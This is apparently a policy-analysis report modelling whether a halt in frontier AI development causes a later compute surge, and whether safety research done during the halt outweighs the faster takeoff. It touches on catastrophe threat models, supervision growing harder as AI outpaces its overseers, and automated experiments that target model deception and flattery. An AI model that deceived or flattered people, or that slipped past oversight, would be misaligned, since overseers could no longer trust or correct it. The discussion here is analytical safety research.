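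Dividing a year by the speed-up also overstates the change somewhat. Compute would have grown during an uninterrupted takeoff too, so some of the speed-up would have happened anyway. In Gan's formula, ten times the research capacity shortens an 18-month takeoff to 2.9 months, about a sixth as long rather than a tenth. A hundred times the capacity shortens it to nine or ten days.

The two calculations also describe different halts. Gan's table starts from the Automated Coder, whereas Plan A, in Gan's summary, stops frontier development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, near the end of the range that Gan models. Until then, according to Davidson, the plan raises capabilities by adding hardware while software stands still. Most of the compute in Davidson's count would therefore be in use, and the danger is that somebody could redirect it to research on better software. After a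 collapse in 2040, AI would climb from the level of human experts to far above it, and Gan's figure of one month is not a forecast for that climb.

Compute would grow only about tenfold during the 2035–2040 halt, at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, compared with a thousandfold in Gan's table. With 2035 as the baseline, the halt would make research only about three times as fast at an elasticity of one half, or five times as fast by Davidson's rule. Davidson can answer that the relevant comparison is with a world that never signed the deal and went through its intelligence explosion in the early 2030s with far fewer chips. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to begin Plan A, but the smaller numbers are the relevant ones for deciding in 2035 whether to add another five years.

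Davidson argues that banned algorithms, as well as chips, could speed up AI progress after the halt. Under Plan A, researchers must publish new methods, and the parties decide which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the banned methods almost at once. Davidson does not estimate the size of this effect, but it would come on top of the 25 and the 600.

### How fast can each overhang be used up?

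Both calculations assume that the backlog is available from the first day. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, from the 2023 debate on pausing, assumes instead that each part of the backlog is used at its own rate. It divides the room for improvement into investment (spending more money), hardware efficiency (more computation per dollar) and software efficiency (more capability per computation). In the model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of these three, and the explosive part of takeoff begins when that sum passes a fixed level.

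Because the level is fixed, a laboratory that has drawn less from one pool must have drawn more from another. If a halt mostly stops software research while hardware improves, the laboratory reaches takeoff with bigger computers and cruder software than it would have had without the halt. It then still has most of the software pool left, which is the largest pool and the one it can use up fastest.

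Before takeoff, all three pools (money, hardware and software) drain at the same slow rate, a little under 4 percent of what remains each year. Once AI systems do most of the research, that rate is multiplied by 100 and divided by a delay specific to each pool. Using more money means building a supercomputer, which takes about 15 months, though the model uses a delay of 10. Improving hardware means making and installing new equipment. Software can be improved without building a supercomputer or installing new equipment.

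The software pool also drains faster when the laboratory has bigger computers. A computer large enough to train a model can run many copies of it as soon as training ends, and those copies can do research. Investing 100 times as much in training allows about 10 times as many copies, and 100 times as many copies produce about 10 times as much research. So 10,000 times the investment allows about 100 times as many copies, which speeds up software progress about tenfold. That is much less than the factor of 100 from Gan's elasticity or the 600 from Davidson's, but it applies to a pool that the halt has also left fuller.

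Two runs of the model show the effect of the extra copies when laboratories use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff. Without the copies, takeoff's top speed rises from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year, and with them it rises from 24 to 52. Neither run simulates a halt. The claim about halts rests on an analogy, because more investment and less software research both mean reaching takeoff with more hardware relative to software.

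The absolute speeds mean very little, as the post states. The model's parameters are partly arbitrary, it was made in 33 hours, and it ignores how much safety research people would have time to do before takeoff. A more detailed model of takeoff speeds gives it some support, since raising the growth of investment there moved the results in the same direction. A commenter objected that the investment pool is not fixed, because world spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years. That weakens the model's case against spending early, and it implies that the pool grows during a halt while nobody spends from it.

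The order in which the sources of catch-up progress take effect is more useful to know than their speeds. Known methods and installed chips come first, while new data centres and chip designs may arrive only after the fast part of takeoff is over. What is ready on the day the halt ends therefore matters far more than the money and factories available to produce more.

### Work that more chips cannot speed up

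Even installed chips take time to bring into use. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing its product. If that applied in full after a five-year halt, a laboratory trying to use a thousand times its old compute would need three extra years, and there would be almost no surge. But part of the lead time is spent raising money and putting up buildings, which could continue during the halt. Epoch AI also expects investors to scale up in steps, checking what each product earns before they pay for the next. A company that already owns the chips has less reason to wait for those earnings, and a government in a race has very little reason to.

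The remaining work is to connect the chips, get the software to run reliably across them, and find out what goes wrong at a size nobody has tried. More chips do not shorten this work and may lengthen it.

Some experiments also have to be run in sequence. If a researcher needs the result of one training run to design the next, a thousand times the compute allows larger runs, or more of them in parallel, but the researcher still has to wait for each result. An elasticity below one accounts for some of this, since it means that extra compute brings diminishing returns, but it doesn't set a minimum time. In Gan's equation, increasing K always speeds up research, however large K already is.

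Suppose that three of the 18 months of an ordinary takeoff are spent on steps that no amount of compute can shorten. Takeoff would then last about 12 months instead of 11 after a one-year halt, and nearly four months instead of one after a five-year halt. These fixed steps make up a larger share of the takeoff after a longer halt, so the bottom rows of the table are much less trustworthy than the top ones.

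The same point applies more strongly to Davidson's figures. If a year-long intelligence explosion includes one month of steps that cannot be shortened, it cannot go more than 12 times faster, so speedups of 25 and 600 times are both impossible. To get through an explosion in a day, a laboratory would have to design, train and test the whole series of successive systems in that time.

A laboratory with plenty of chips can avoid some of the waiting. It can spread a small experiment over more chips to get the result sooner, up to a point. It can also run the likely follow-up experiments before the first result comes in and discard most of them. AI researchers might also find improvements that need no new training run, such as better ways of organising the work of many copies. For an AI that already does all the programming, the minimum time therefore seems to be more than zero but less than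 several months.

The number of AI systems doing research may also grow more slowly than the number of chips. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* acknowledges that it may greatly overestimate the effect of extra copies, because developers keep finding ways to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer. If a system needs a thousand times as much computation to reach expert level, the same chips can run only a thousandth as many expert-level copies.

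### Compute that customers are using

The table assumes that research gets its old share of compute back on the first day, but by then customers will depend on the chips that served them during the halt.

Gan shows that a laboratory that starts takeoff late can follow the ordinary path exactly, at the ordinary pace, with a smaller share of its compute. After a one-year halt, the laboratory has four times as much compute, so it needs only 12.5 percent of it for research instead of 50. If customers, contracts or regulators keep research below that share, there is no surge. At 10 percent, for instance, takeoff would last about 19 months.

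After two years the threshold is about 3 percent, and after five it is about 0.05 percent. With compute growing at that rate, almost any amount of research would produce a surge. A laboratory that could recover only 10 percent of its compute after a five-year halt would still finish takeoff in about two months. Customers' claims on chips would slow the surge significantly after a short halt but hardly at all after a long one, unless compute has grown much more slowly than Gan assumes.

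A laboratory could instead cut off its customers and give capability research 95 percent of its compute. After a one-year halt, takeoff would then last a little under nine months instead of eleven. The gain is small, again because progress grows only with the square root of compute. A government that pooled the chips of several companies would gain more.

### What if there is no software-driven explosion?

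Davidson's speed-ups apply to a software-driven intelligence explosion, and nobody knows whether that process would sustain itself. Ord finds only that it might, and the agents in METR's test soon stopped finding improvements. If the process stalls early, there may be no explosion for a backlog of chips to accelerate.

A surge can happen without feedback, though. In Gan's model, the feedback is the tenfold rise in φ(F) between the two milestones. If research instead stays as productive as it was with the Automated Coder, takeoff without a halt lasts 30 months rather than 18. It lasts about 21 months after a one-year halt and about two and a half months after a five-year halt. The surge in these cases comes entirely from the stored compute. But it requires the elasticity to stay at one half even when compute has grown a thousandfold, and there is no direct evidence for jumps that large.

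Davidson describes a case in which a long halt makes a software-driven explosion possible. Without a halt, AI researchers might always have too few chips for their experiments, which would prevent such an explosion. A long halt would remove that shortage. When the halt collapsed, the same AI systems would have a hundred or ten thousand times as much compute, and an explosion could start.

For this to happen, the chips have to arrive before the AI systems that would use them. Without a halt, compute would also have kept growing, probably faster because stronger products bring in more money, and the shortage would eventually have eased. Davidson's case therefore needs an ordinary takeoff slow enough to avoid an explosion but quick enough to finish before chips became plentiful. If takeoff would have taken ten years, as some of the slower forecasts allow, AI researchers would have had most of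 the same chips without a halt, and the explosion might have come in the middle of takeoff instead of after a halt collapsed.

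## Is a fast rise more dangerous than a slow one?

Under Gan's equations, a five-year halt shortens an 18-month takeoff to about a month. That speed makes a catastrophe more likely if developers need time to find and fix faults, but it reduces people's exposure if the danger comes from living alongside a risky system until a safer one replaces it.

### Less time to find and fix faults

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that developers make AI safe through repeated testing and correction. They observe how a system behaves, work out what went wrong, change it and observe it again. Complex systems rarely work the first time, so safety depends on how often developers can repeat this before a fault becomes disastrous. If capabilities rise gradually, each new system is only a little stronger than the last, and developers can use older systems they have already tested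 to help check it. After a jump, the new system may be far more capable than its developers and every system they trust. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such jumps, and that even a moderately sudden rise was much more dangerous than a smooth one.

Many people who disagree with Belrose about pausing accept this point. Nate Soares of MIRI has compared building safe AI to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that developers should limit the number of situations in which they get only one attempt. Belrose disagreed with MIRI about what would happen without a pause. Belrose expected gradual progress, because extra training compute brings diminishing returns, and feared that a pause would replace it with a jump.

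Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on gradual improvement, though in a narrower sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that capabilities will not leap ahead as long as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. Developers can then test their safety methods on each generation of systems and prepare for the next few increases in scale. Shah and colleagues think developers would very likely have missed some major problem if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work.

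Shah and colleagues do not assume any limit on how much progress can happen in a month. They find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and set off a runaway feedback loop, which would leave people "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". They would respond by letting AI systems take over more of the safety work.

The plan could therefore work for ten ordinary steps in a month, if AI systems can do enough of the checking, but not for one step ten times as large. A catch-up surge could take either form. A laboratory that restarts with 16 times its old compute could train a series of larger and larger models and test each one, only faster than before. If it instead put all the compute into one run, the inputs would jump and the plan's assumption would fail. Belrose's argument is stronger against the single large run, because there would be no intermediate systems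 whose failures might serve as a warning. Laboratories have a commercial reason to go in steps, since a single large run risks wasting most of the extra compute.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Belrose's argument does not show how large the danger is. That can be estimated with Bostrom's distinction between state hazards and step hazards, which Gan uses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state hazard, whose risk accumulates over time, and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a step hazard, which is a single event.

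Gan applies the distinction to every level of capability. Without any safety knowledge, the total hazard of a takeoff without pauses is

H = ∫ h(F) / v(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, v(F) is how fast capability rises at that level, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Doubling the speed halves the first integral and leaves the second unchanged.

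Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, do the same accounting for technology in general over the whole future. They find that if the danger depends only on the level of technology, speeding up along a given path never makes an eventual catastrophe more likely. A civilisation that stops permanently at a level with any hazard will eventually suffer a catastrophe. If later technology is safe enough, faster progress means less time at the dangerous levels before it. In one of their examples, where the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent. A revised version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

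Getting through a dangerous period quickly helps only if the period after it is safe. Gan assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, for example because an AI that surpasses top experts and remains under human control could help align its successors. If that AI were still dangerous, a surge would bring people to the most dangerous level faster and leave them there.

### A halt in which nobody learns anything

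Gan isolates the effect of the surge in this accounting by assuming that safety research achieves nothing, either during the halt or afterwards. Gan also assumes that half of the total hazard is state hazard and that an uninterrupted takeoff has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff still lowers that probability by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70 percent.

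The twelve-month halt lowers total hazard from 1.386 to 1.213 because it avoids more exposure after the restart than it adds during the wait. The system that the laboratory holds in place has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the wait adds 0.028 to total hazard. After the restart, the laboratory spends 6.8 fewer months climbing than it would have without the halt, and it would have spent much of that time with far more dangerous systems. The shorter climb removes 0.201, which leaves a net reduction of 0.173.

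If the pause starts later, the laboratory has to hold a more dangerous system for the twelve months. In Gan's equations, the system's state hazard reaches about 0.022 a month by month 12.8, more than nine times the starting level. A pause starting then adds as much exposure as the faster climb avoids, and one starting any later raises the probability of catastrophe. With a 36-month takeoff, a pause at the start lowers the probability by 2.30 percentage points, and the break-even point is month 30.

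Slowing capability research is worse than pausing it, because a pause puts all the waiting at the lowest capability level, where systems are least dangerous. When safety research achieves nothing, a rule that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of compute stretches takeoff to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points.

The result therefore depends heavily on how much more dangerous systems become as they improve. Gan's state hazard rises about 250-fold over takeoff, mostly because of how the model is set up. Gan assumes that half of the danger at every level comes from time spent there. A laboratory at full speed passes through the top levels about 28 times as fast as the bottom ones, so the monthly hazard at the top has to be very high for time spent there to account for half of the danger.

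The pause's effect depends on how steeply state hazard rises. If it rose only ninefold, with the same total over an uninterrupted takeoff, the pause would lower the probability by only about a quarter of a point under the same equations. If state hazard were constant, the pause would raise the probability by about 4.6 points, because takeoff would end five months later and every month would be equally dangerous. Nobody has measured how state hazard changes with capability, so it is uncertain whether the pause would raise or lower the probability.

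The size of the effect also depends on the 75 percent starting point, which many people would consider far too high. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. If an uninterrupted takeoff carried a 10 percent risk, with all hazards scaled down in proportion, the 12-month pause would lower that risk by about 1.2 percentage points.

### How sharply would danger have to rise with speed?

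All these results assume that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. Gan cautions that a surge could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* makes the same point about technology in general, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

An exponent makes the condition precise. Let step hazard per month be k × v^p, where v is speed. Crossing a capability range of width ΔF takes ΔF / v months, so

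total step hazard = k × v^p × ΔF / v = k × ΔF × v^(p − 1)

A faster crossing is more dangerous than a slower one if the exponent p is above 1, safer if p is below 1, and equally dangerous if p is 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has the same exponent, which they call ζ.

The table shows what happens if a laboratory crosses the whole range ten times as fast. It uses Gan's even split between state and step hazard at the ordinary speed and leaves out exposure during the pause.

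| Exponent p | Total step hazard (ordinary speed = 1) | Total state hazard (ordinary speed = 1) | Probability of catastrophe, if 75 percent at ordinary speed | Probability of catastrophe, if 10 percent at ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 53 percent | 6 percent |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 90 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | over 99 percent | 41 percent |

A faster crossing also reduces state hazard, so it isn't more dangerous overall if the exponent p is only slightly above 1. With the even split, doubling the speed does net harm only if p is above about 1.6. The threshold falls to about 1.3 for a tenfold speed-up and about 1.15 for a hundredfold one, because once state hazard is close to zero, more speed can barely reduce it further, while step hazard keeps growing.

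We can apply the same exponent, p, to Gan's 12-month pause without changing the step hazard at ordinary speed. The laboratory restarts at twice its ordinary speed, and by the end of takeoff it is still about 35 percent faster than it would have been at the same level without the pause. At p = 1.5, the pause still lowers the probability of catastrophe, but by about 1.1 percentage points instead of 4.7. At p = 2, the pause raises that probability by about 2.7 points. The break-even exponent is a little over 1.6.

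### What could push the exponent above 1?

Gan sets p at 1, as the economist Charles Jones does implicitly when he models technological progress as Russian roulette. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave its value open. None of them estimates p, so the case for a higher value depends on how a surge might go wrong in practice.

Evaluators might have too much to test. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that some safety work covers any number of experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, reduces the risk from every biological laboratory by the same proportion. Other safety measures, such as protective equipment, have to be repeated in every laboratory. Much AI testing looks like the second kind. Shah and colleagues want developers to argue in detail that a system is safe, and they want red teams, people who try to make the system misbehave, to attack its safeguards.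 Much of this work has to be repeated for a new system with new capabilities.

Suppose evaluators can test every new system when development runs at the ordinary pace, but cannot test any faster, and an untested system is five times as dangerous as a tested one. At ten times the pace, they test a tenth of the systems, and step hazard over the whole range is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 times as high, which corresponds to a p of about 1.7. At a hundred times the pace, it is just under 5 times as high, and p falls to about 1.35. A constant exponent therefore exaggerates the danger of extreme speeds, because the most that speed can do is remove all the protection testing provides. If overloaded testing is the only reason a faster rise is more dangerous, a tenfold speed-up can match p = 2 only if testing at the ordinary pace removes at least 90 percent of the danger.

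So the danger of a surge depends on how well developers would cope without one. People who think ordinary testing catches most dangerous faults have good reason to worry about a surge, while those who think it misses most of them should worry less about speed and more about building the systems at all.

Evaluators could also get faster. A laboratory with 16 times its old compute can run far more automated tests, and trusted older systems could do some of the checking. But Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens. If developers hand the checking to systems that fell far behind during the surge, running more copies of those systems may not help much.

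Governments and courts have no such way to speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this matters even though the danger depends only on the technology and the safety measures in place. The hazard at time t is A × x. Technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^k, while x, which represents policies and safety tools that improve on their own schedule, falls as (1 + t)^(−2). If k is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time and civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If k is 1.5, the hazard adds up without limit and catastrophe is certain. Technology passes through the same levels in both cases, but in the second it reaches them before the safety measures are ready.

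A surge could do the same thing if capabilities rose in weeks while legislatures and regulators took their usual months or years to respond. This is a problem even at p = 1, because the danger at each capability level then depends on when AI reaches it. But institutions have the whole pause to prepare, so they may be better prepared when the surge starts than they would have been at the same capability level without a pause.

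A race between developers is harder to fit into the exponent. If three laboratories climb the same range, each takes its own steps, so the total step hazard is about three times that of one laboratory at any speed. This makes a race dangerous whether it is fast or slow. Racing raises p only if laboratories gain speed by skipping tests, or if they all need the same evaluators in the same weeks. A collapse could encourage both, because the halt may have let followers catch up with the leader. Several laboratories would then restart together, and none would have a lead that would give it time to be careful. Shah and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom on safety and call for shared standards to prevent it.

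There is also a reason why a high exponent might do less harm than the table suggests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a society that gives up some consumption to reduce risk, and does so optimally. Faster progress makes the danger greater at the time, which leads such a society to restrain risky uses more. Once restraint is under way, a brief acceleration raises total risk only if

p > 1 + β / (γ − 1)

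Here β measures how strongly restraint reduces hazard, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The model requires β to be greater than 1, and standard estimates put γ at 2 or less, so p would have to be above 2. Before restraint begins, the threshold is still 1.

This probably doesn't help much after a collapse. The formula applies to a brief acceleration under a government that sets the best possible policy at every moment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that bad policy could reverse the result. A government that has just abandoned a pause because a rival is ahead is unlikely to show more restraint as the danger grows.

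### Total time or time with powerful systems?

The person who wrote *Cruxes for overhang*, the AI Impacts analysis discussed earlier, replied under Belrose's essay. They agreed that a surge would be bad but argued that Belrose overstates how large and harmful it would be.

On size, the reply suggests that something other than the cost of compute was limiting the largest training runs, since nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on one. Returns may fall off sharply once a run is a few hundred times larger than established models, or large clusters may be hard to coordinate. If so, a stock of cheap chips would not lead to a sudden leap. This argument has weakened since 2023, because the largest runs have kept growing about fivefold a year.

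Another objection in the reply is that takeoff would probably be fast even without a pause, because AI systems already help to improve AI. If so, Belrose's comparison between a smooth rise and a jump is too favourable to continuing without a pause, since the pause would only make an already fast takeoff faster.

The remaining disagreement is about which kind of time matters more. Belrose values time spent with powerful systems, because their failures are the ones developers most need to study. The reply's author gives more weight to the total time before powerful systems arrive, and would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay. The author cites being more pessimistic than Belrose about how hard alignment is and more optimistic that research on existing systems will carry over to stronger ones.

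In Gan's model, the laboratory spends about 2.9 months in the upper half of the capability range, where three quarters of the danger lies, if there is no halt. After a one-year halt, it spends about 2.1 months there. The halt therefore leaves developers a little over three weeks less with the most dangerous systems but gives them an extra year before capabilities start to rise. Even if a week with a powerful system is worth ten weeks of earlier research, the extra year is worth more than the time lost.

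A five-year halt cuts the 2.9 months with powerful systems to about a week. That further loss still looks small beside five years, but it leaves developers almost no time to act on a warning. Belrose's objection then no longer depends on how much early research is worth relative to late research, because a week may be too short to find a serious fault, fix it and test the fix.

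## Would safety work and institutions built during the pause offset the jump?

Developers who get only a week with the most powerful systems can still use everything they learned beforehand. For example, a training method that stopped AI systems from deceiving people at every level of capability would protect people just as well whether those systems arrived within a month or over a year and a half. A supporter of long pauses can therefore accept that a surge would happen, and even that speed is dangerous, but still argue that every system after the restart would be so much safer that the world comes out ahead. Whether that is right depends on how fast safety knowledge grows compared with the stock of chips.

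### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, which starts at zero and multiplies both state hazard and step hazard by e^(−S). Research adds to it at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

Here σ is what a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute. The multiplier y(s) depends on safety's actual share, s, and equals 1 at 5 percent. Gan sets σ at 0.086, so a month of research removes about 8 percent of all later hazard, and a year removes about 64 percent.

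Half of this learning comes from studying systems the laboratory has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. If a laboratory gives safety all the compute that a pause frees from capability research, that share rises from 5 to 55 percent, and learning becomes 2.16 times as fast, reaching 0.186 a month. A year at that rate removes 89 percent of later hazard.

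Gan simulates pauses of this kind by two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. If neither pauses, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent, compared with 75 percent for a single country developing at full speed with no rival. If both pause for 12 months, the probability falls to 27 percent. It falls to 6.7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. These figures include the surge, because the countries restart at full speed with all the chips that have accumulated. In these runs, the extra knowledge gained during the pause easily outweighs the surge.

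A 48-month pause leaves a risk of 1.5 percent, which is hardly better than a 36-month pause. By the same equations, about 1.3 percentage points of that risk come from living with the existing system during the pause.

All these pauses run to their agreed end. But in Gan's equations, an unplanned ending is no worse than a planned one. A longer pause that collapsed after 24 months would therefore also leave a risk of 6.7 percent, as long as both countries restarted together.

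The low figures depend on the danger ending as soon as the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it then uses its AI to protect everyone. If the danger lasts until the follower also completes its takeoff, the risk is 79 percent after a 24-month pause, compared with 99 percent in a race. The follower is so dangerous partly because Gan assumes that it learns about safety half as fast as the leader, a difference that a treaty could try to reduce. A slower takeoff also makes pauses less effective. If takeoff would ordinarily last 36 months, the risk is 26.1 percent after a 24-month pause and 10.3 percent after a 36-month pause.

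### What the surge takes back

A faster takeoff leaves less time to learn during takeoff. If safety research keeps its usual share throughout, safety knowledge at any capability level depends only on when AI reaches that level. A 12-month halt delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months, so developers finish with about five extra months of safety learning.

A laboratory that gives its freed compute to safety research during a 12-month halt adds 2.23 to S and loses 0.58 because takeoff is shorter. The net gain of 1.65 cuts the danger at the end of takeoff by about four fifths.

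The simplest kind of national pause, in which customers get all the compute, does much worse. Learning continues at half its usual rate. A 12-month halt adds 0.52 to S, but the shorter takeoff subtracts 0.58, so developers reach the end of takeoff knowing slightly less about safety than they would have without a pause. Under Gan's equations, such a pause has to last about 21 months before they end up knowing more. This kind of pause might still reduce risk by shortening exposure to dangerous systems, but the result does not support the claim that pauses increase safety knowledge.

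### A break-even rule

If step hazard per month rises with speed to a power p above 1, safety knowledge has to make up for the extra danger. The following rule is this report's own calculation, which combines Gan's knowledge stock with that exponent.

Let m be monthly safety learning during the pause and g the monthly growth of research capacity. After a pause of d months, development restarts e^(gd) times as fast, and the pause has added md to S. Compared with no pause, the step hazard of each unit of capability gained just after the restart is multiplied by

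e^((p − 1)gd) × e^(−md)

A longer pause makes this smaller if

m > (p − 1)g, or equivalently p < 1 + m/g

With safety research at its usual share, m is 0.086. In Gan's figures, research capacity doubles every year, so g is 0.058 and the limit on p is about 2.5. Davidson's figures for the early years of Plan A are less favourable and give a g of about 0.094. The table shows the limit for three ways of using compute during the pause, all using Gan's learning rates.

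| Use of compute during the pause | Monthly safety learning, m | Limit on p with Gan's compute growth | Limit on p with Davidson's compute growth and speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get everything | 0.043 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 0.086 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Safety research also gets the freed compute | 0.186 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

If development halts for five years while safety research keeps its usual share and compute grows at Gan's rate, development restarts 32 times as fast, but learning during the halt cuts hazard to about 0.6 percent of its old level. At p = 2, the speed penalty is 32, so step hazard just after the restart is 32 × 0.0057, or about a fifth of what it would have been without the halt. At p = 3, the penalty is 32 squared, and step hazard is almost six times as high as without the halt.

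The rule in the second row still holds exactly for systems that arrive later in takeoff, because both speed and knowledge then depend only on the date. The third row is too cautious for those systems. The first row is too generous, because the shorter takeoff removes time when learning would have been faster than during the pause.

For any value of p, a longer pause lowers state hazard after the restart, because people spend less time at each level and the systems are safer. A longer pause also adds exposure to the existing system, but this is small at the start of takeoff and shrinks as knowledge grows.

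Nobody has measured p, but the earlier example of overloaded evaluators gave a value of about 1.7 for a tenfold speed-up. That is below the limits in the last two rows, so a longer pause would still help. With Davidson's inputs, the outlook also improves over time, because compute growth slows after the early 2030s. When compute grows by 0.2 factors of ten a year, the limit with safety research at its usual share rises to about 4.2. On these numbers, the surge is most likely to outpace safety learning in the first few years of a pause, while the chip stock is still growing fast.

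### Where the learning rate comes from

The limit on p is only as reliable as the figure of 0.086, which rests on a guess. The AI Futures Project guessed that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this policy as a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research and no growth in compute, then calculates how productive the research must be to lower the probability to 40 percent. The low risks after two- and three-year pauses are therefore extrapolated from one group's guess about a different policy. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe.

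If research were a quarter as productive, the limit on the exponent p would be about 1.4 at the usual share and 1.8 with the freed compute. Davidson's inputs would lower these limits to about 1.2 and 1.5. An exponent of 1.7 would then exceed three of the four limits, and each extra month of pause would usually make the climb after the restart more dangerous.

### Would alignment research stall?

Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that safety researchers would have little left to learn if they could study only models like GPT-4 or weaker ones, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they turned to theory, philosophical argument and toy problems. Belrose judged that most of this work had achieved little and that some of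 it had spread misleading ideas. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions, and thought plausible speculation would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute it.

Researchers in 2016 had no capable language models, whereas researchers during a pause would have the best ones that exist, which weakens the comparison. In Gan's scenario, these would include an AI that can do all the programming in AI research. Belrose's own main example of progress is training models on human ratings of their answers. Laboratories developed that method on models weaker than GPT-4 and kept using it with stronger ones.

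Belrose's better point is that safety and capability research are closely connected. Training on human ratings made models safer and also much more useful, so a ban on capability research could easily cover such work. A government might have to check that each safety project would not advance capabilities before approving it, which takes time. In Gan's pause, researchers and chips move smoothly from capability research to safety research, which might not happen in a real pause.

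A partial stall would affect long pauses most. Gan's learning rate stays constant throughout the pause, as if researchers never ran out of things to learn from the same systems. The break-even rule depends on learning in the latest month. Suppose learning halves every year while research capacity keeps doubling. At p = 2, with all the freed compute going to safety, extending the pause lowers the step hazard just after the restart only until about month 20. With safety research at its usual share, extending the pause stops helping after about seven months.

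### Evidence from automated safety research

Some of the best recent evidence on whether researchers can keep learning from existing models comes from an experiment in which AI did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received scores on three to five safety tests. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

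The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. In another experiment, agents worked for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten faults at once. So researchers can still learn something useful from old, small models, and some of what they learn carries over to bigger ones.

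Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method did better than the best human one on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But a laboratory would have the same advantage during a pause, because it could run thousands of such attempts on compute no longer used for capability research.

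If so, Gan's model may be too pessimistic in one respect, because its rate of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the total. Suppose instead that the half of safety learning that uses compute grew with the square root of total compute, as capability research does. After two years of chips doubling every six months, a laboratory that gave safety research its usual share would be learning about safety 2.5 times as fast as at the start. The chips that speed up the surge would then also speed up safety work.

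The experiment doesn't show how much these faults contribute to catastrophe, so nobody can convert its scores into a value for σ. It also depended on good tests built by people. When the agents worked towards a single test, their gains did not carry over to other tests. People therefore have to keep inventing tests for faults that existing models may not yet have, and Belrose's objection is strongest for this part of the work.

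### Knowledge that does not carry over

A method that works on a model 4.7 times larger may still fail on one that surpasses every human expert. Gan tests what happens if half of all safety knowledge stops being useful by the end of takeoff. In these runs, the laboratory resumes at its ordinary pace after the pause, so there is no surge. A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if all the knowledge stays useful, and to about 31 percent if only half does.

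Gan then adds Belrose's assumption that stronger AI models are better to learn from. In Gan's model, if early safety knowledge fades and safety research becomes three times as productive over takeoff, the best time for the pause moves from the start to month 9.2, but the remaining risk falls only from 30 to 27 percent. Without fading, higher productivity does not change the best time, because an early pause protects people from more of what follows.

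Losing half the knowledge matters more for the break-even rule. For the most capable systems after a long pause, the limit on p falls from 2.5 to about 1.7 at the usual safety share, and from 4.2 to 2.6 with the freed compute. Most of the danger in Gan's model comes late in takeoff, so these lower limits are more relevant.

### Knowledge that turns out to be wrong

Researchers can also think they have learned something when they have not. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could produce convincing but badly mistaken assurances, even if the AI systems doing it are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of alignment research has no clear test of success, and human judgement about it is often poor. For instance, researchers have to decide whether good behaviour in an experiment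 shows that a much stronger system will behave well in the world.

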